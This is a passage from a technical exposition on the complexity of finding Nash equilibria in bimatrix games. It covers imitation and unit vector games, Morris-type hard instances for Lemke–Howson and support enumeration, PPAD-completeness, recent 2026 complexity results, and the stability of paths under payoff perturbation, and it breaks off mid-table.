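The two facets with label i are now zᵢ = 0 and (Cz)ᵢ = 1. At a completely labeled vertex z, each strategy therefore either has probability zero in z or is a best response to z itself. Every such vertex except the origin is a symmetric equilibrium after rescaling. Savani and von Stengel call the method of following a Lemke path on this polytope the symmetric Lemke–Howson algorithm.

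For m = 2, the polytope can be the quadrilateral from the construction of payoff matrices. With the labels 1221, it gives this symmetric game:

| | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| **Row 2** | 3, 3 | −3, −3 |

The Lemke path leads to the symmetric equilibrium, in which both players play their first strategy with probability 3/4. But the game also has two pure equilibria, row 1 with column 4 and row 2 with column 3. The ordinary Lemke–Howson algorithm doesn't require the players to use the same strategy. With missing label 1, it starts at row 1, adds column 4 as the best response, and stops because row 1 is the best response to column 4.

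Larger games have the same shortcut. If we drop an odd-numbered label from 1ᵐ0ᵐ, the 1 jumps right to position m+1, which has label m. If we drop an even-numbered label, the 1 jumps left, wrapping around to position 2m, which has label 1. So the best response to every odd-numbered strategy is strategy m, and the best response to every even-numbered strategy is strategy 1. Since m is even, strategies 1 and m are best responses to each other. Lemke–Howson reaches one of the two resulting pure equilibria after two or three moves, whichever label we drop.

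### Imitation games

In *From Imitation Games to Kakutani*, McLennan and Tourky (2005) found a way to remove the asymmetric equilibria. One player, the imitator, earns 1 for matching the opponent's strategy and 0 otherwise, so the imitator's payoff matrix is the identity. The other player, the mover, can have any payoffs.

If player 1 becomes the imitator and player 2 keeps the payoffs in Cᵀ, the 2×2 game changes to:

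| | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 3 | 1, −3 |

Column 4 is still the best response to row 1, but player 1's best response to column 4 is now row 2. The best response to row 2 is column 3, and the best response to column 3 is row 1, so neither pure equilibrium remains. The only equilibrium is x = (3/4, 1/4) with y = (1/2, 1/2).

A strategy x is an equilibrium strategy of the imitator exactly when (x, x) is a symmetric equilibrium of the original game. If (x, y) is an equilibrium of the imitation game, player 1 uses only rows that match player 2's most likely columns, so player 2 plays every strategy in the support of x. Player 2 plays only best responses to x, so these strategies are all best responses to x, which makes (x, x) a symmetric equilibrium. Conversely, if (x, x) is a symmetric equilibrium, let player 2 mix equally over the support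 of x. Player 2 then uses only best responses, and player 1 cannot gain by leaving that support.

The 3×3 game from the first section is an imitation game too. The symmetric game with the same payoffs for player 2 has three equilibria. In one of them, both players use (1/3, 2/3, 0). In the other two, one player uses (1/2, 1/2, 0) and the other uses (0, 2/3, 1/3). Only the first equilibrium has a counterpart in the imitation game.

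Imitation games look like a narrow special case, but a method that solves them can solve every bimatrix game. Gale, Kuhn and Tucker showed in 1950 how to combine the two payoff matrices of a zero-sum game into one symmetric game, and the same step works for any m×n game with positive payoffs. The combined matrix is

C = [ 0  A ; Bᵀ  0 ],

with m+n rows and columns. Each equilibrium of the original game corresponds to one symmetric equilibrium of the new game, and therefore to an equilibrium of an imitation game of the same size. *Imitation Games and Computation* draws the conclusion that finding one equilibrium is equally hard, up to a polynomial factor, for bimatrix games, for imitation games, and for symmetric equilibria of symmetric games.

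Later work on complexity uses the same correspondence. *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs* (2024) uses it to transfer a hardness result from symmetric games in which both players always receive the same payoff. The proof in *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026) also converts a symmetric game into an imitation game.

### Why Lemke–Howson follows the Lemke path

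Removing the asymmetric equilibria leaves only one place for Lemke–Howson to end, but it doesn't prove that the path there is long. The path is long because Q is a cube with labels j and m+j on opposite sides, as in the 3×3 game, so each move in Q exchanges a label j for m+j, or the reverse.

Suppose a move in P picks up label m+j. The next move, in Q, drops m+j and picks up j. The next move in P must then drop j, leaving the facet where xⱼ = 0. On Morris's polytope, the facet the path has just reached in P and the one it now leaves both have label j, so this is the Lemke rule. If the move in P picks up j instead, the same happens with the two facets exchanged.

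In the eight-move path of the 3×3 game, for example, move 1 picks up label 6, move 2 exchanges it for label 3, and move 3 drops label 3. Without the moves in Q, the path becomes a Lemke path with four moves. The path for missing label 3 has five moves and the path for missing label 6 has seven. Both make the same three moves in P, so their lengths differ only because of the moves in Q.

Researchers had treated Lemke–Howson as a special case of Lemke's method because it follows a Lemke path on the product polytope P×Q. McLennan and Tourky showed that one can also obtain every Lemke path by running Lemke–Howson on an imitation game. Morris's paths therefore give a second proof that Lemke–Howson can take exponentially many moves from every starting choice.

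In Morris's imitation game, each Lemke–Howson path has twice as many moves as the Lemke path. For m = 10, the paths have 44 to 196 moves, while those in Γ(10,10) have 68 to 1,596. For m = 100, the shortest path has about 18 billion moves.

Some imitation games have only short Lemke paths. McLennan and Tourky originally used imitation games to prove Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. In their proof, the mover chooses one of m points, the imitator's choice determines an image point, and the mover's payoff is minus the squared distance between the chosen point and the image point. If the points lie in a space of fixed dimension, every Lemke path has length at most polynomial in m.

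### Unit vector games

Imitation games are square, and the only equilibrium of Morris's game is completely mixed, so support enumeration can find it at once by trying full support. A game needs more columns than rows to make the support hard to guess. Savani and von Stengel therefore use unit vector games, which Balthasar introduced in 2009 for a different purpose. In these games, each column j gives player 1 a payoff of 1 in a single row, ℓ(j), and 0 in all the others. Several columns can have the same row ℓ(j), and player 2's payoffs are arbitrary.

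One labeled polytope is again enough to describe the game. This is P with label i on the facet xᵢ = 0, as before, but label ℓ(j) instead of m+j on the facet for column j. Its completely labeled points, apart from the origin, are player 1's equilibrium strategies. If player 1 uses row i at such a point, some column j with ℓ(j) = i must be a best response. Player 2 picks one such column for each row in the support and plays the chosen columns with equal probability.

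To see what happens to the Lemke–Howson paths, put all the columns with the same ℓ(j) into a group. At any vertex of Q, player 2 uses at most one column from each group. A move in Q can therefore do three things:

- A column enters a group in which no column was in use.
- A column leaves and its group becomes empty.
- A column replaces another column of the same group.

In each case, the labels that the move in Q drops and picks up belong to the same row i. The next move in P therefore leaves the other facet with label i, as the Lemke path does. So for a row i, the Lemke–Howson path with missing label i makes the same moves in P as the Lemke path with missing label i. For a column j, the Lemke–Howson path with missing label j makes the same moves in P as the Lemke path with missing label ℓ(j). An m×n unit vector game therefore has m+n possible missing labels but only m different paths in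 P, and adding columns doesn't add any new paths there.

### Permutation games

Before building a hard example, Savani and von Stengel consider permutation games, a very simple kind of unit vector game that they studied with McLennan. Player 1's matrix is the identity, and player 2's is the identity with its columns rearranged. Each pure strategy then has exactly one reply that earns 1. Following these replies divides the rows into cycles. In an equilibrium, both players mix equally over all the strategies in one or more of these cycles, so a game with k cycles has 2ᵏ − 1 equilibria.

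Permutation games with a single cycle, described earlier, are slow to solve with a search that starts with small supports but easy for Lemke–Howson.

If the permutation is random, a game with n rows has n equilibria on average. The number becomes 2ᵏ if we also count the empty set of cycles. We can build the permutation one row at a time. The n-th row forms its own cycle with probability 1/n, which doubles the number, and otherwise joins an existing cycle, which leaves it unchanged. This multiplies the average by (n+1)/n. The average is 2 for one row, so it is n + 1 for n rows, or n without the empty set. By contrast, games with independent random payoffs have exponentially many equilibria on average.

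A random permutation of n elements has a single cycle with probability 1/n. The full supports form an equilibrium in every permutation game, but Savani and von Stengel leave open whether nonsquare games whose matrices both consist of unit vectors can be hard for support enumeration.

### Triple Morris games

The harder example has m rows and 3m columns. P is a dual cyclic polytope with 4m facets. The first m facets again have the labels 1 to m, and the others have the labels στσ, where τ is σ written backwards. For m = 6, the whole string is

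123456 645231 132546 645231.

Savani's thesis contains the first version of these games, with the players' roles exchanged.

For m = 2, P is a polygon with eight sides, and the following payoffs give a small example:

| | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 | Col. 7 | Col. 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0, 15 | 1, 14 | 1, 12 | 0, 9 | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| **Row 2** | 1, 0 | 0, 5 | 0, 9 | 1, 12 | 1, 14 | 0, 15 |

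As player 1 moves probability from row 1 to row 2, player 2's best response runs through the columns from left to right. Neighboring columns tie when row 2 has probability 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 5/6. A tie gives an equilibrium only if player 1's best responses to the two columns are different rows, which happens for columns 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. The game therefore has three equilibria.

In general there are 3^(m/2) equilibria, and player 1 uses every row in each of them. The proof follows the bits of a completely labeled vertex, starting with label m. Label m appears on facet m and once in each of the three blocks σ, τ and σ.

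1. If the vertex lies on facet m, it lies on no other facet with label m. Gale evenness then puts it on facet m−1 too, and going on to the left in the same way gives 1ᵐ0³ᵐ, which is the origin.
2. If the vertex does not lie on facet m, it must get label m from one of the three blocks. That gives three choices.
3. Whichever block it is, the neighboring bit must also be 1, because a single 1 between two 0s violates Gale evenness. This neighbor has label m−2 in all three blocks.
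4. The vertex therefore doesn't lie on facet m−2. Facet m−1 now has a 0 on both sides, so its bit must be 0 as well. Label m−1 has to come from one of the three blocks, which gives three choices again.

Continuing like this divides the labels into m/2 pairs. For m = 6, the pairs are {6, 4}, {5, 2}, and {3, 1}. Each pair can come from any of the three blocks, so there are 3^(m/2) equilibria. Morris's original polytope has only one block, so it gives a single equilibrium.

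The extra columns don't shorten the Lemke–Howson paths. Every Lemke path makes the same jumps as on Morris's original polytope and never uses the block τ. Some paths wrap around the end of the string and use the last block instead of the first, but both blocks have the labels σ, so labels are still dropped and picked up in the same order. The length of the shortest path still grows like 1.25ᵐ. The 4m missing labels lead to only m/2 + 1 of the equilibria, or 11 of 59,049 for m = 20.

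For support enumeration, if the columns are in random order and the search tests only sets of m columns, the formula for the expected number of tests gives about 3.897ᵐ/√m, up to a constant factor. This is much more than for Γ(d,2d), but it overstates the difficulty, because player 1's payoffs show which columns form a group. Player 1 uses all the rows in equilibrium, so player 2 must use exactly one column from each group. That leaves 3ᵐ candidates, and the average number of tests is just under 3^(m/2), or about 1.732ᵐ.

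| m | Equilibria | Average tests, any m columns | Average tests, one column per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 49.6 | 8.2 |
| 6 | 27 | 663 | 26.1 |
| 10 | 243 | about 123,000 | 242 |
| 20 | 59,049 | about 71 billion | 59,048 |

The last column is the fairer measure. Savani and von Stengel point out that distorting the polytope Q would hide the groups, but the game would no longer be a unit vector game.

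### Comparing the families

In the following table, m is the number of rows in every family, so d = m in the games Γ. The exponential terms omit constant factors. The last column assumes that the search starts with the largest possible supports.

| Family | Size | Equilibria | Shortest Lemke–Howson path | Longest Lemke–Howson path | Average support tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation game with one cycle | m × m | 1 | 2m | 2m | 1 |
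| Morris's symmetric game | m × m | many | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Morris's imitation game | m × m | 1 | 1.25ᵐ | 1.55ᵐ | 1 |
| Triple Morris game | m × 3m | 1.73ᵐ | 1.25ᵐ | 1.55ᵐ | 1.73ᵐ with groups, 3.90ᵐ/√m without |
| Γ(d,d) | m × m | 1 | 1.43ᵐ | 2.06ᵐ | 1 |
| Γ(d,2d) | m × 2m | 2.41ᵐ/√m | 1.43ᵐ | 2.06ᵐ | 1.66ᵐ |

One polytope is therefore enough to make both methods take exponential time. Using one shortens the proofs, but it also shortens the Lemke–Howson paths. With 20 rows, the shortest path has 392 moves in the triple Morris game and 3,192 in Γ(20,40). Support enumeration needs more tests on the triple Morris game, about 59,000 on average even if it uses the groups, compared with about 17,000 for Γ(20,40).

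No imitation game can match the longest paths of Γ(d,d) when d is large. In an imitation game, Q is a cube with 2ᵐ vertices, so every path has fewer than 2 · 2ᵐ moves. For m = 20, this limit is 2,097,152, and the longest path in Γ(20,20) already has 2,178,308 moves.

The figures for Morris's games also don't apply to a program that recognizes the labeled polytope, because such a program can find a completely labeled bitstring quickly by solving a matching problem.

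## Are these games hard for every algorithm, or only for these two?

Someone who knows how Γ(d,2d) is built doesn't need exponential time to solve it. Shuffling the columns hides the equilibrium supports from a program that only tests supports, but the payoffs still determine the shape of P, and a few moves along the edges of P are enough to recover the columns' original order.

### Undoing the shuffle

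Savani describes these moves. They start at the origin of P, which has the bitstring 1ᵈ0²ᵈ, and never leave P. For d = 4 there are four of them:

| Pivot | Drops | New vertex of P | Picks up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | row 1 | 011110000000 | the column in position 5 |
| 2 | row 4 | 011011000000 | the column in position 6 |
| 3 | the column in position 5 | 011001100000 | the column in position 7 |
| 4 | the column in position 6 | 011000110000 | the column in position 8 |

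The shuffle renumbers the columns but leaves the shape of P unchanged, so each jump still ends in the same position. The column number that the first pivot picks up must therefore belong to the column that originally came first. After d pivots, the program has identified the original first d columns. These form an equilibrium support, and solving linear equations then gives the probabilities. For d = 20 this takes 20 pivots, while Lemke–Howson needs at least 3,192 moves.

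In Γ(2,4), P is a hexagon, and the pivots simply walk around it, meeting the columns in their original order.

Shuffling the rows as well doesn't make the game much harder. The program must then find the rows that were originally row 1 and row d, which takes between 2 and d + 1 pivots in Q. It can't tell from these pivots which row is which. If it swaps them, the d pivots in P go around the string in the other direction and find the last d columns instead of the first d. Those columns are also an equilibrium support, so 2d + 1 pivots are always enough.

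### Solving Morris's games by matching

The games built from a single dual cyclic polytope have a different shortcut, which turns the search for a completely labeled bitstring into a problem about graphs. Take Morris's label string for m = 6:

1 2 3 4 5 6 6 4 5 2 3 1.

Draw one dot for each of the six labels, and connect two labels by an edge whenever they are next to each other in the string. The last label also counts as a neighbor of the first. Leaving out the two places where a label is next to itself, this gives ten edges:

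12, 23, 34, 45, 56, 64, 45, 52, 23, 31.

Since m is even, Gale evenness means the 1s of a valid bitstring form pairs of neighbors around the circle. Each pair selects one edge. The vertex is completely labeled exactly when its three edges touch every label once, which makes them a *perfect matching*. The starting vertex 111111000000 is the matching 12, 34, 56. The equilibria are the other perfect matchings.

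We can find one by removing the edge 12. Label 1 then has only the edge 31, so the new matching must use it. With 1 and 3 taken, the only partner left for label 2 is 5, so 6 must be matched with 4. The new matching is 64, 52, 31, which occupies the last six positions of the string. Its bitstring is 000000111111, which represents the equilibrium that the Lemke path reaches after 16 moves.

The choices aren't always forced in this way, but Jack Edmonds showed in 1965 how to find a perfect matching in any graph in polynomial time. A second matching must leave out at least one edge of the first, so we can find one by excluding each edge of the first matching in turn and searching for a perfect matching without it. This takes at most m/2 searches.

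The label string traces a closed walk that uses every edge of the graph once, so an even number of edges meet at each dot. A graph with this property is called an Euler graph. *Oriented Euler Complexes and Signed Perfect Matchings* (Végh and von Stengel, 2015) uses the property to find a second perfect matching in time almost proportional to the number of edges. For m = 20, the graph has 20 dots and fewer than 40 edges, while the longest Lemke path has 8,118 moves.

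The same method solves the triple Morris games. For m = 6, the longer label string contains each of the edges 64, 52 and 31 three times. Each way of choosing one copy of each edge gives one of the 27 equilibria. If the columns are in random order, pivots like Savani's can first restore the original order.

Both shortcuts depend on Gale evenness and don't help with general games, but they show that no family of this kind can be hard for every algorithm. If someone can write down an equilibrium for each game in a family, a program can check whether its input belongs to the family and, if so, print the known equilibrium. The long paths are therefore evidence only about algorithms that don't check for the construction.

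### Starting from a random point

Lemke–Howson has only m+n paths, and in the hard games all of them are long. A natural remedy is an algorithm with more starting points. Lemke published one in 1965 for linear complementarity problems, in which the variables come in pairs and at least one variable in each pair must be zero. Equilibria fit this form because each pure strategy has a pair of variables, its probability and the amount by which its payoff falls short of a best response, and at least one of them is zero.

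In a version by von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman, the user can choose any pair of mixed strategies as the starting point. The algorithm follows a path on which each player puts weight z₀ on the starting strategy and the remaining weight on best responses. The weight z₀ starts at 1 and can rise as well as fall along the path. The algorithm stops when z₀ reaches 0, because both players then use only best responses. There are infinitely many starting pairs, so a program can choose one at random and try another if the path is too long.

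Savani extends Lemke's algorithm further, so that it can start from a guessed support. The program first checks whether the guess gives an equilibrium and, if not, starts pivoting from there. Unlike Lemke–Howson, this version can fail. Savani gives a 3×3 example in which the path follows an infinite edge and never reaches a solution.

A 1986 result by Nimrod Megiddo gave some reason to hope that the choice of start matters. He analyzed Lemke's algorithm on random complementarity problems that don't come from games. The expected number of steps is exponential with the usual starting direction (1, 1, …, 1), but only quadratic with the direction (ε, ε², …, εⁿ) for a very small ε. Savani asked whether a randomized version of Lemke's algorithm would solve the hard games quickly on average, but left the question open.

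### Tests on the square games

In *Combining local search techniques and path following for bimatrix games* (2012), Gatti, Patrini and colleagues ran Lemke's algorithm on a set of games that included the square games Γ(d,d) for every even d from 2 to 18. They used d random starting points for each game. Even the shortest paths grew exponentially with d, as they do for Lemke–Howson.

They also looked for a way to recognize starting pairs that give short paths. They found no correlation between path length and how close the starting pair is to an equilibrium, measured by how much either player could gain by deviating.

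This evidence against random starting points is not very strong. The largest game has only 18 strategies per player, and its shortest Lemke–Howson path has 1,220 moves, which a computer makes in an instant, so the tests show a trend over nine small games, not an actual failure. They also used only a few dozen starting points, so a small share of starts could still give short paths. Unlike the result for Lemke–Howson, this one has not been proved.

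Gatti and colleagues also tested Lemke–Howson with random restarts. The program picks one of the m+n paths at random, follows it for a fixed number of moves, and then switches to another. Once it has tried every path, it raises the limit. Restarting can't help on Γ(d,d), because every path is long.

Restarting in the middle of a path doesn't help either. A program that could jump to a random point on a path of length l would land within c moves of the end with probability about c/l. On the shortest path in Γ(100,100), with a limit of a billion moves per attempt, this probability is about one in 11 million. In practice the program might not land on the right path, since a vertex pair that lacks one label may belong to a closed loop.

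### Results on other games

On more ordinary games, restarts are very effective. Gatti and colleagues used GAMUT, a program that generates many types of test games, to produce games with up to 150 strategies per player. They compared Lemke–Howson with restarts, support enumeration starting with small supports, and a method based on integer programming, allowing each ten minutes per game. The table gives the share of 150×150 games solved and the average time for four of the twelve hardest types.

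| Type of game | Lemke–Howson with restarts | Support enumeration | Integer programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random payoffs | 100%, 0.13 s | 60%, 4.8 s | 50%, 160 s |
| Graphical games | 100%, 0.16 s | 90%, 3.6 s | 10%, 124 s |
| Polymatrix games | 100%, 0.14 s | 90%, 1.1 s | 60%, 161 s |
| Random correlation between the players' payoffs | 80%, 177 s | 20%, 18 s | 10%, 254 s |

In most of these types, the average path is long but a few are short, and switching paths after 20 moves quickly finds a short one. Only the games with randomly correlated payoffs stayed difficult, and in at least one of them even the shortest path seemed to grow exponentially.

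The same team designed a local search that moves from vertex to vertex of one best-response polytope. At each vertex x, a linear program finds the reply y that leaves the players with the smallest incentive to deviate. The search moves to a neighboring vertex if this incentive is smaller there, and restarts elsewhere if no neighbor improves on it. When the incentive is zero, the search has found an equilibrium.

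They never ran this search on Γ(d,d) because their linear programming software could not do the exact arithmetic that the larger hard games require. On ten correlated 100×100 games that the other methods had failed to solve, it found no exact equilibrium in ten minutes. It did find strategies from which neither player could gain more than about 0.0004 by deviating, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. So local search may be a good way to approximate an equilibrium, but these results don't suggest that it would find the exact equilibrium of a hard game.

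### Listing the vertices

Another general method is to list the vertices of P and look for a partner in Q for each one. The program *lrsNash*, which Avis, Rosenberg, Savani and von Stengel published in 2010, uses this method to find all the equilibria of a game. Ickstadt and colleagues call it the best method for that task. If the number of rows d is fixed and the number of columns n grows, P has at most on the order of n^(d/2) vertices for even d, while support enumeration has to test on the order of nᵈ supports. In some games nearly every vertex belongs to an equilibrium, so no method that lists all the equilibria can be much faster than listing the vertices.

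If only one equilibrium is needed, the program could stop as soon as it finds one. Savani expected this to take exponential time on Γ(d,2d) too, but did not analyze it because there are many ways to order the vertices. The natural starting point is the origin, and every equilibrium is at least d edges away from it in both polytopes. Exponentially many vertices are within d edges of the origin.

A rough benchmark for vertex enumeration is the average number of vertices a program would check to find an equilibrium if they came in random order. It is only rough because real programs move along edges instead. In Γ(20,40), where d = 20, P has about 12.3 billion vertices, and about 8.1 million of them belong to equilibria. The formula for random search gives an average of about 1,500 vertices, compared with 17,000 supports for support enumeration. For general d, the average number of vertices grows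 like 1.45ᵈ, slightly faster than the length of the shortest Lemke–Howson path. By this benchmark, vertex enumeration would be better than support enumeration on these games, but still exponential.

### The end-of-line problem

To show that every algorithm is slow on some game, one has to study the problem of finding an equilibrium itself, because testing can't prove this. Christos Papadimitriou took a first step in 1994 by defining the class PPAD, partly with the Lemke–Howson algorithm in mind.

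PPAD contains the search problems that can be converted in polynomial time into one problem, *End of the Line*. Its input is two circuits, S for "successor" and P for "predecessor", which each map n-bit strings to n-bit strings. Here P is a circuit, not a polytope. The circuits define a directed graph on all 2ⁿ strings, with an arrow from x to y if S(x) = y and P(y) = x. At most one arrow leaves each string and at most one enters it, so the graph consists of separate lines, loops and isolated points. The string 0ⁿ has an arrow leaving it but none entering, so it starts a line. The task is to find any other string that starts or ends a line.

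For n = 2, the circuits might give S(00) = 10 and S(10) = 11, with P(10) = 00 and P(11) = 10, and each circuit leaves its other inputs unchanged. The graph is the line 00 → 10 → 11 plus the isolated point 01, so the answer is 11. This is easy with four strings, but n = 100 gives about 10³⁰ strings, and the circuits can still be small enough to write down. The line must end somewhere, and anyone can check a proposed answer with a few evaluations of S and P, but the difficulty is finding one without following the line.

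Finding an equilibrium has this form. For a fixed missing label k, the strings represent the vertex pairs that have all labels except possibly k. The pair (0, 0) takes the place of 0ⁿ, and a single pivot computes the next or previous pair. S must determine which of the two neighbors is next from the current pair alone. The determinant signs that give each equilibrium its index also give the path's direction at every pair.

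### What follows from PPAD-completeness

So finding an equilibrium is no harder than End of the Line, and, surprisingly, it is no easier either. A series of preprints proved this for fewer and fewer players within a few months in 2005. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed that every problem in PPAD can be converted into finding an equilibrium of a four-player game. Chen and Deng, and independently Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, reduced the number of players to three, and Chen and Deng then reduced it to two. Finding an equilibrium of a bimatrix game is therefore *PPAD-complete*.

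In outline, the proof draws the unknown line as a thin path through a cube. It defines a continuous function on the cube that moves every point noticeably, except near the ends of the line other than the known start. It then builds a game whose equilibrium probabilities carry out the arithmetic needed to evaluate the function. Any equilibrium of this game gives a point that the function barely moves, which must therefore lie near one of those ends and identifies it.

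A polynomial-time algorithm for bimatrix games would therefore give one for every other problem in PPAD, including approximating Brouwer fixed points and equilibrium prices in some market models. Most researchers doubt that such an algorithm exists. One reason is that, as Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved in 1989, an algorithm that can only evaluate a function at chosen points, without access to its formula, may need exponentially many evaluations to approximate a fixed point. An algorithm could still get around this limit by using the formula.

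PPAD-completeness and the hard games answer different questions:

| | Hard games such as Γ(d,2d) | PPAD-completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Which algorithms must be slow? | Lemke–Howson, and support enumeration in random order | All of them |
| Does it rest on an unproved assumption? | No | Yes, that some problem in PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithm |
| On which games? | Explicit ones | Unknown, and possibly different ones for each algorithm |

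Neither result implies the other. Lemke–Howson would still need exponentially many moves on Γ(d,d) even if someone found a polynomial-time algorithm for bimatrix games. Conversely, PPAD-completeness doesn't imply that every game is hard. Savani's pivots solve Γ(d,2d) in polynomial time, and large families of games are easy, including zero-sum games and rank-1 games, in which the two payoff matrices sum to a matrix of rank one. Ickstadt and colleagues note that one equilibrium of a rank-1 game can be found in polynomial time, although such a game can have exponentially many equilibria.

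Removing the assumption from the last column would be extremely difficult. Anyone can check a proposed equilibrium in polynomial time, so if P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could also find one. A proof that no such algorithm exists would therefore prove P ≠ NP. But a proof of P ≠ NP would probably not show that every algorithm is slow on some bimatrix games. Megiddo and Papadimitriou showed that finding an equilibrium cannot be NP-hard unless NP = co-NP. Few researchers believe that NP = co-NP, which would mean that every "no" answer to an NP problem has a short proof, as every "yes" answer does.

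### Finding the end of a particular path

End of the Line accepts any end as an answer, even the end of a different line. Finding the end of the line that starts at 0ⁿ is much harder. For bimatrix games, this means finding the equilibrium that Lemke–Howson returns for a given missing label. Savani and von Stengel cite a 2013 proof by Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani that this problem is PSPACE-complete.

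PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP. Lemke–Howson needs little memory because it stores only the current vertex pair. Completeness means that, conversely, any computation with polynomial memory can be converted into a Lemke–Howson path whose final equilibrium gives the result. A method that quickly found the end of any such path would therefore quickly solve every problem in PSPACE.

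The problem of finding an equilibrium with the same index as the one Lemke–Howson returns lies between the two. The title of *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* indicates that this problem is complete for the class PPADS. In the PPADS version of End of the Line, a solution must be the end of a line, not the start of another one.

PSPACE-completeness gives a second reason to expect long paths, because if Lemke–Howson always took a polynomial number of moves, every problem in PSPACE would have a polynomial-time algorithm. This argument again depends on an unproved assumption, here that P ≠ PSPACE, but the proof that the paths in Γ(d,d) are long does not. The end of a long path can still be easy to find. In Γ(d,d), a single test of the full supports finds it.

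### The results of 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics, many of them in complexity theory. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog of Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, comments that none of them brings P versus NP closer to being settled. Two entries in a list of the results, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), are close to the subject of bimatrix games:

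- One is a "quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". PCP theorems transfer hardness from exact problems to approximate ones, so this kind of theorem builds on the hardness of PPAD and doesn't prove it.
- The other is a set of quasipolynomial algorithms, which are only slightly slower than polynomial ones, for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. Solving these games is a problem in PPAD, but nobody has shown that it is PPAD-complete. The new algorithms therefore don't carry over to bimatrix games.

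Later that month OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a standard assumption in proofs of hardness. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula with three variables per clause, takes time at least 2^(cn) for some c > 0, where n is the number of variables. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^O(n log log n / √log n), up to a polynomial factor.

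This does not give a faster way to find equilibria. According to the post, the algorithm can also replace a computation that guesses an answer and checks it in T steps, and the replacement takes 2^O(T (log log T)³ / √log T) steps. Reading the payoffs of an n×n game takes about n² steps, so T is at least that large, and the resulting bound is far worse than the roughly 4ⁿ tests of support enumeration.

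No one has proved that bimatrix games are hard for every algorithm, because such a proof would also settle P versus NP. That problem was still open on December 3, 2026, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) called it the biggest open problem in mathematics.

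## How far can the payoffs be changed before the long paths disappear?

The exact path lengths for Γ(d,d) and the other families assume exact payoffs. A game whose payoffs are slightly off, because they were measured or rounded, still has long paths if the errors are small enough. For large d, the errors must be extremely small.

### Why very small changes have no effect

At any vertex of P in a nondegenerate m×n game, m inequalities are tight, and as equations they have exactly one solution. The other n inequalities hold strictly. A small enough change in the payoffs moves the solution only slightly and keeps those n inequalities strict, so the solution is still a vertex on the same m facets. Since P has finitely many vertices, some positive bound on the change works for all of them.

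No new vertices can appear either. Two old vertices joined by an edge still share m − 1 facets after the change, so the edge remains. Each old vertex has exactly m edges, all leading to other old vertices. A new vertex would therefore have no connection to the old ones, which is impossible because any two vertices of a polytope are connected by a walk along edges.

The same holds for Q. Both polytopes keep their combinatorial types and labels, and a Lemke–Howson path depends only on these, so every path makes the same moves as before. The probabilities shift a little, but the equilibrium supports stay the same, so the average number of tests in support enumeration does not change.

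Preserving a single path requires even less. The path stays the same as long as the vertices it visits remain vertices with the same labels, even if P and Q change elsewhere.

### Changing one payoff in the 3×3 game

In the 3×3 game of Savani and von Stengel, let us replace the payoff 3 in matrix B with a variable b. P then consists of the nonnegative points with bx₂ ≤ 1, 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ ≤ 1 and 4x₁ ≤ 1. Tracing all six paths by hand gives these results:

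| Value of b | x in the equilibrium | y in the equilibrium | Moves for missing labels 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b < 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 7, 2, 3, 9, 2, 5 |
| 2 < b < 4 | (1 − 2/b, 2/b, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 8, 4, 5, 8, 4, 7 |
| b > 4 | (1/2, 2/b, 1/2 − 2/b) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 |

The value of b can change from its original 3 by almost 1 in either direction without affecting any path. As b increases towards 4, the vertices (1/4, 1/4, 0) and (1/2 − 1/b, 1/b, 0) of P approach each other. They meet at b = 4, which gives the degenerate game from the first section. Above 4, the two vertices separate again along a different edge, and P has the combinatorial type of a cube.

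At b = 2, the facet for column 4 shrinks to a single point. When b < 2, column 5 always gives player 2 a higher payoff than column 4, so the facet disappears.

Every path changes length outside the stable range, and some get longer. Above 4, the longest path shrinks from 8 moves to 6, and the shortest grows from 4 to 6. Below 2, one path grows to 9 moves.

### How small is small enough?

Cramer's rule, which expresses the solution of a linear system as a quotient of determinants, gives a general guarantee. If the payoffs are whole numbers between 0 and H, then at a vertex of P the room left in any inequality that is not tight is a positive fraction with denominator at most m!·Hᵐ, so it is at least 1/(m!·Hᵐ). The number of digits needed to stay within the stable range is therefore at most polynomial in the input size. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* uses a similar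 estimate to choose a safe size for a perturbation of the right-hand sides of the inequalities, rather than of the payoffs.

This guarantee is cautious, and many games tolerate much larger changes. The hard games are sensitive, however, and a version of Γ(4,4) with simple payoffs shows how much. Multiplying a row of B by a positive number only rescales one coordinate of P. Adding a constant to a row of B raises player 2's payoff from every column equally. Neither change affects the combinatorial type. With tᵢ = i on the moment curve and d even, such changes reduce player 2's payoff in row i and column d+j to

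(−1)^(i+1) / (d + j − i).

To check that this works, let v be player 2's best-response payoff against x, and let

p(t) = (t − 1)(t − 2)⋯(t − d) · (v − Σᵢ (−1)^(i+1) xᵢ/(t − i)).

Multiplying out shows that p is a polynomial of degree at most d. At t = i, its value is a positive multiple of xᵢ. At t = d+j, its value is a positive multiple of the amount by which column d+j falls short of v. So p is nonnegative at 1, …, 2d and zero exactly at the labels of x among them. When p has d zeros, it changes sign at each one, which implies Gale evenness.

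As Savani shows, player 1's matrix consists of the same numbers in a different order. For d = 4, the game is:

| | Column 5 | Column 6 | Column 7 | Column 8 |
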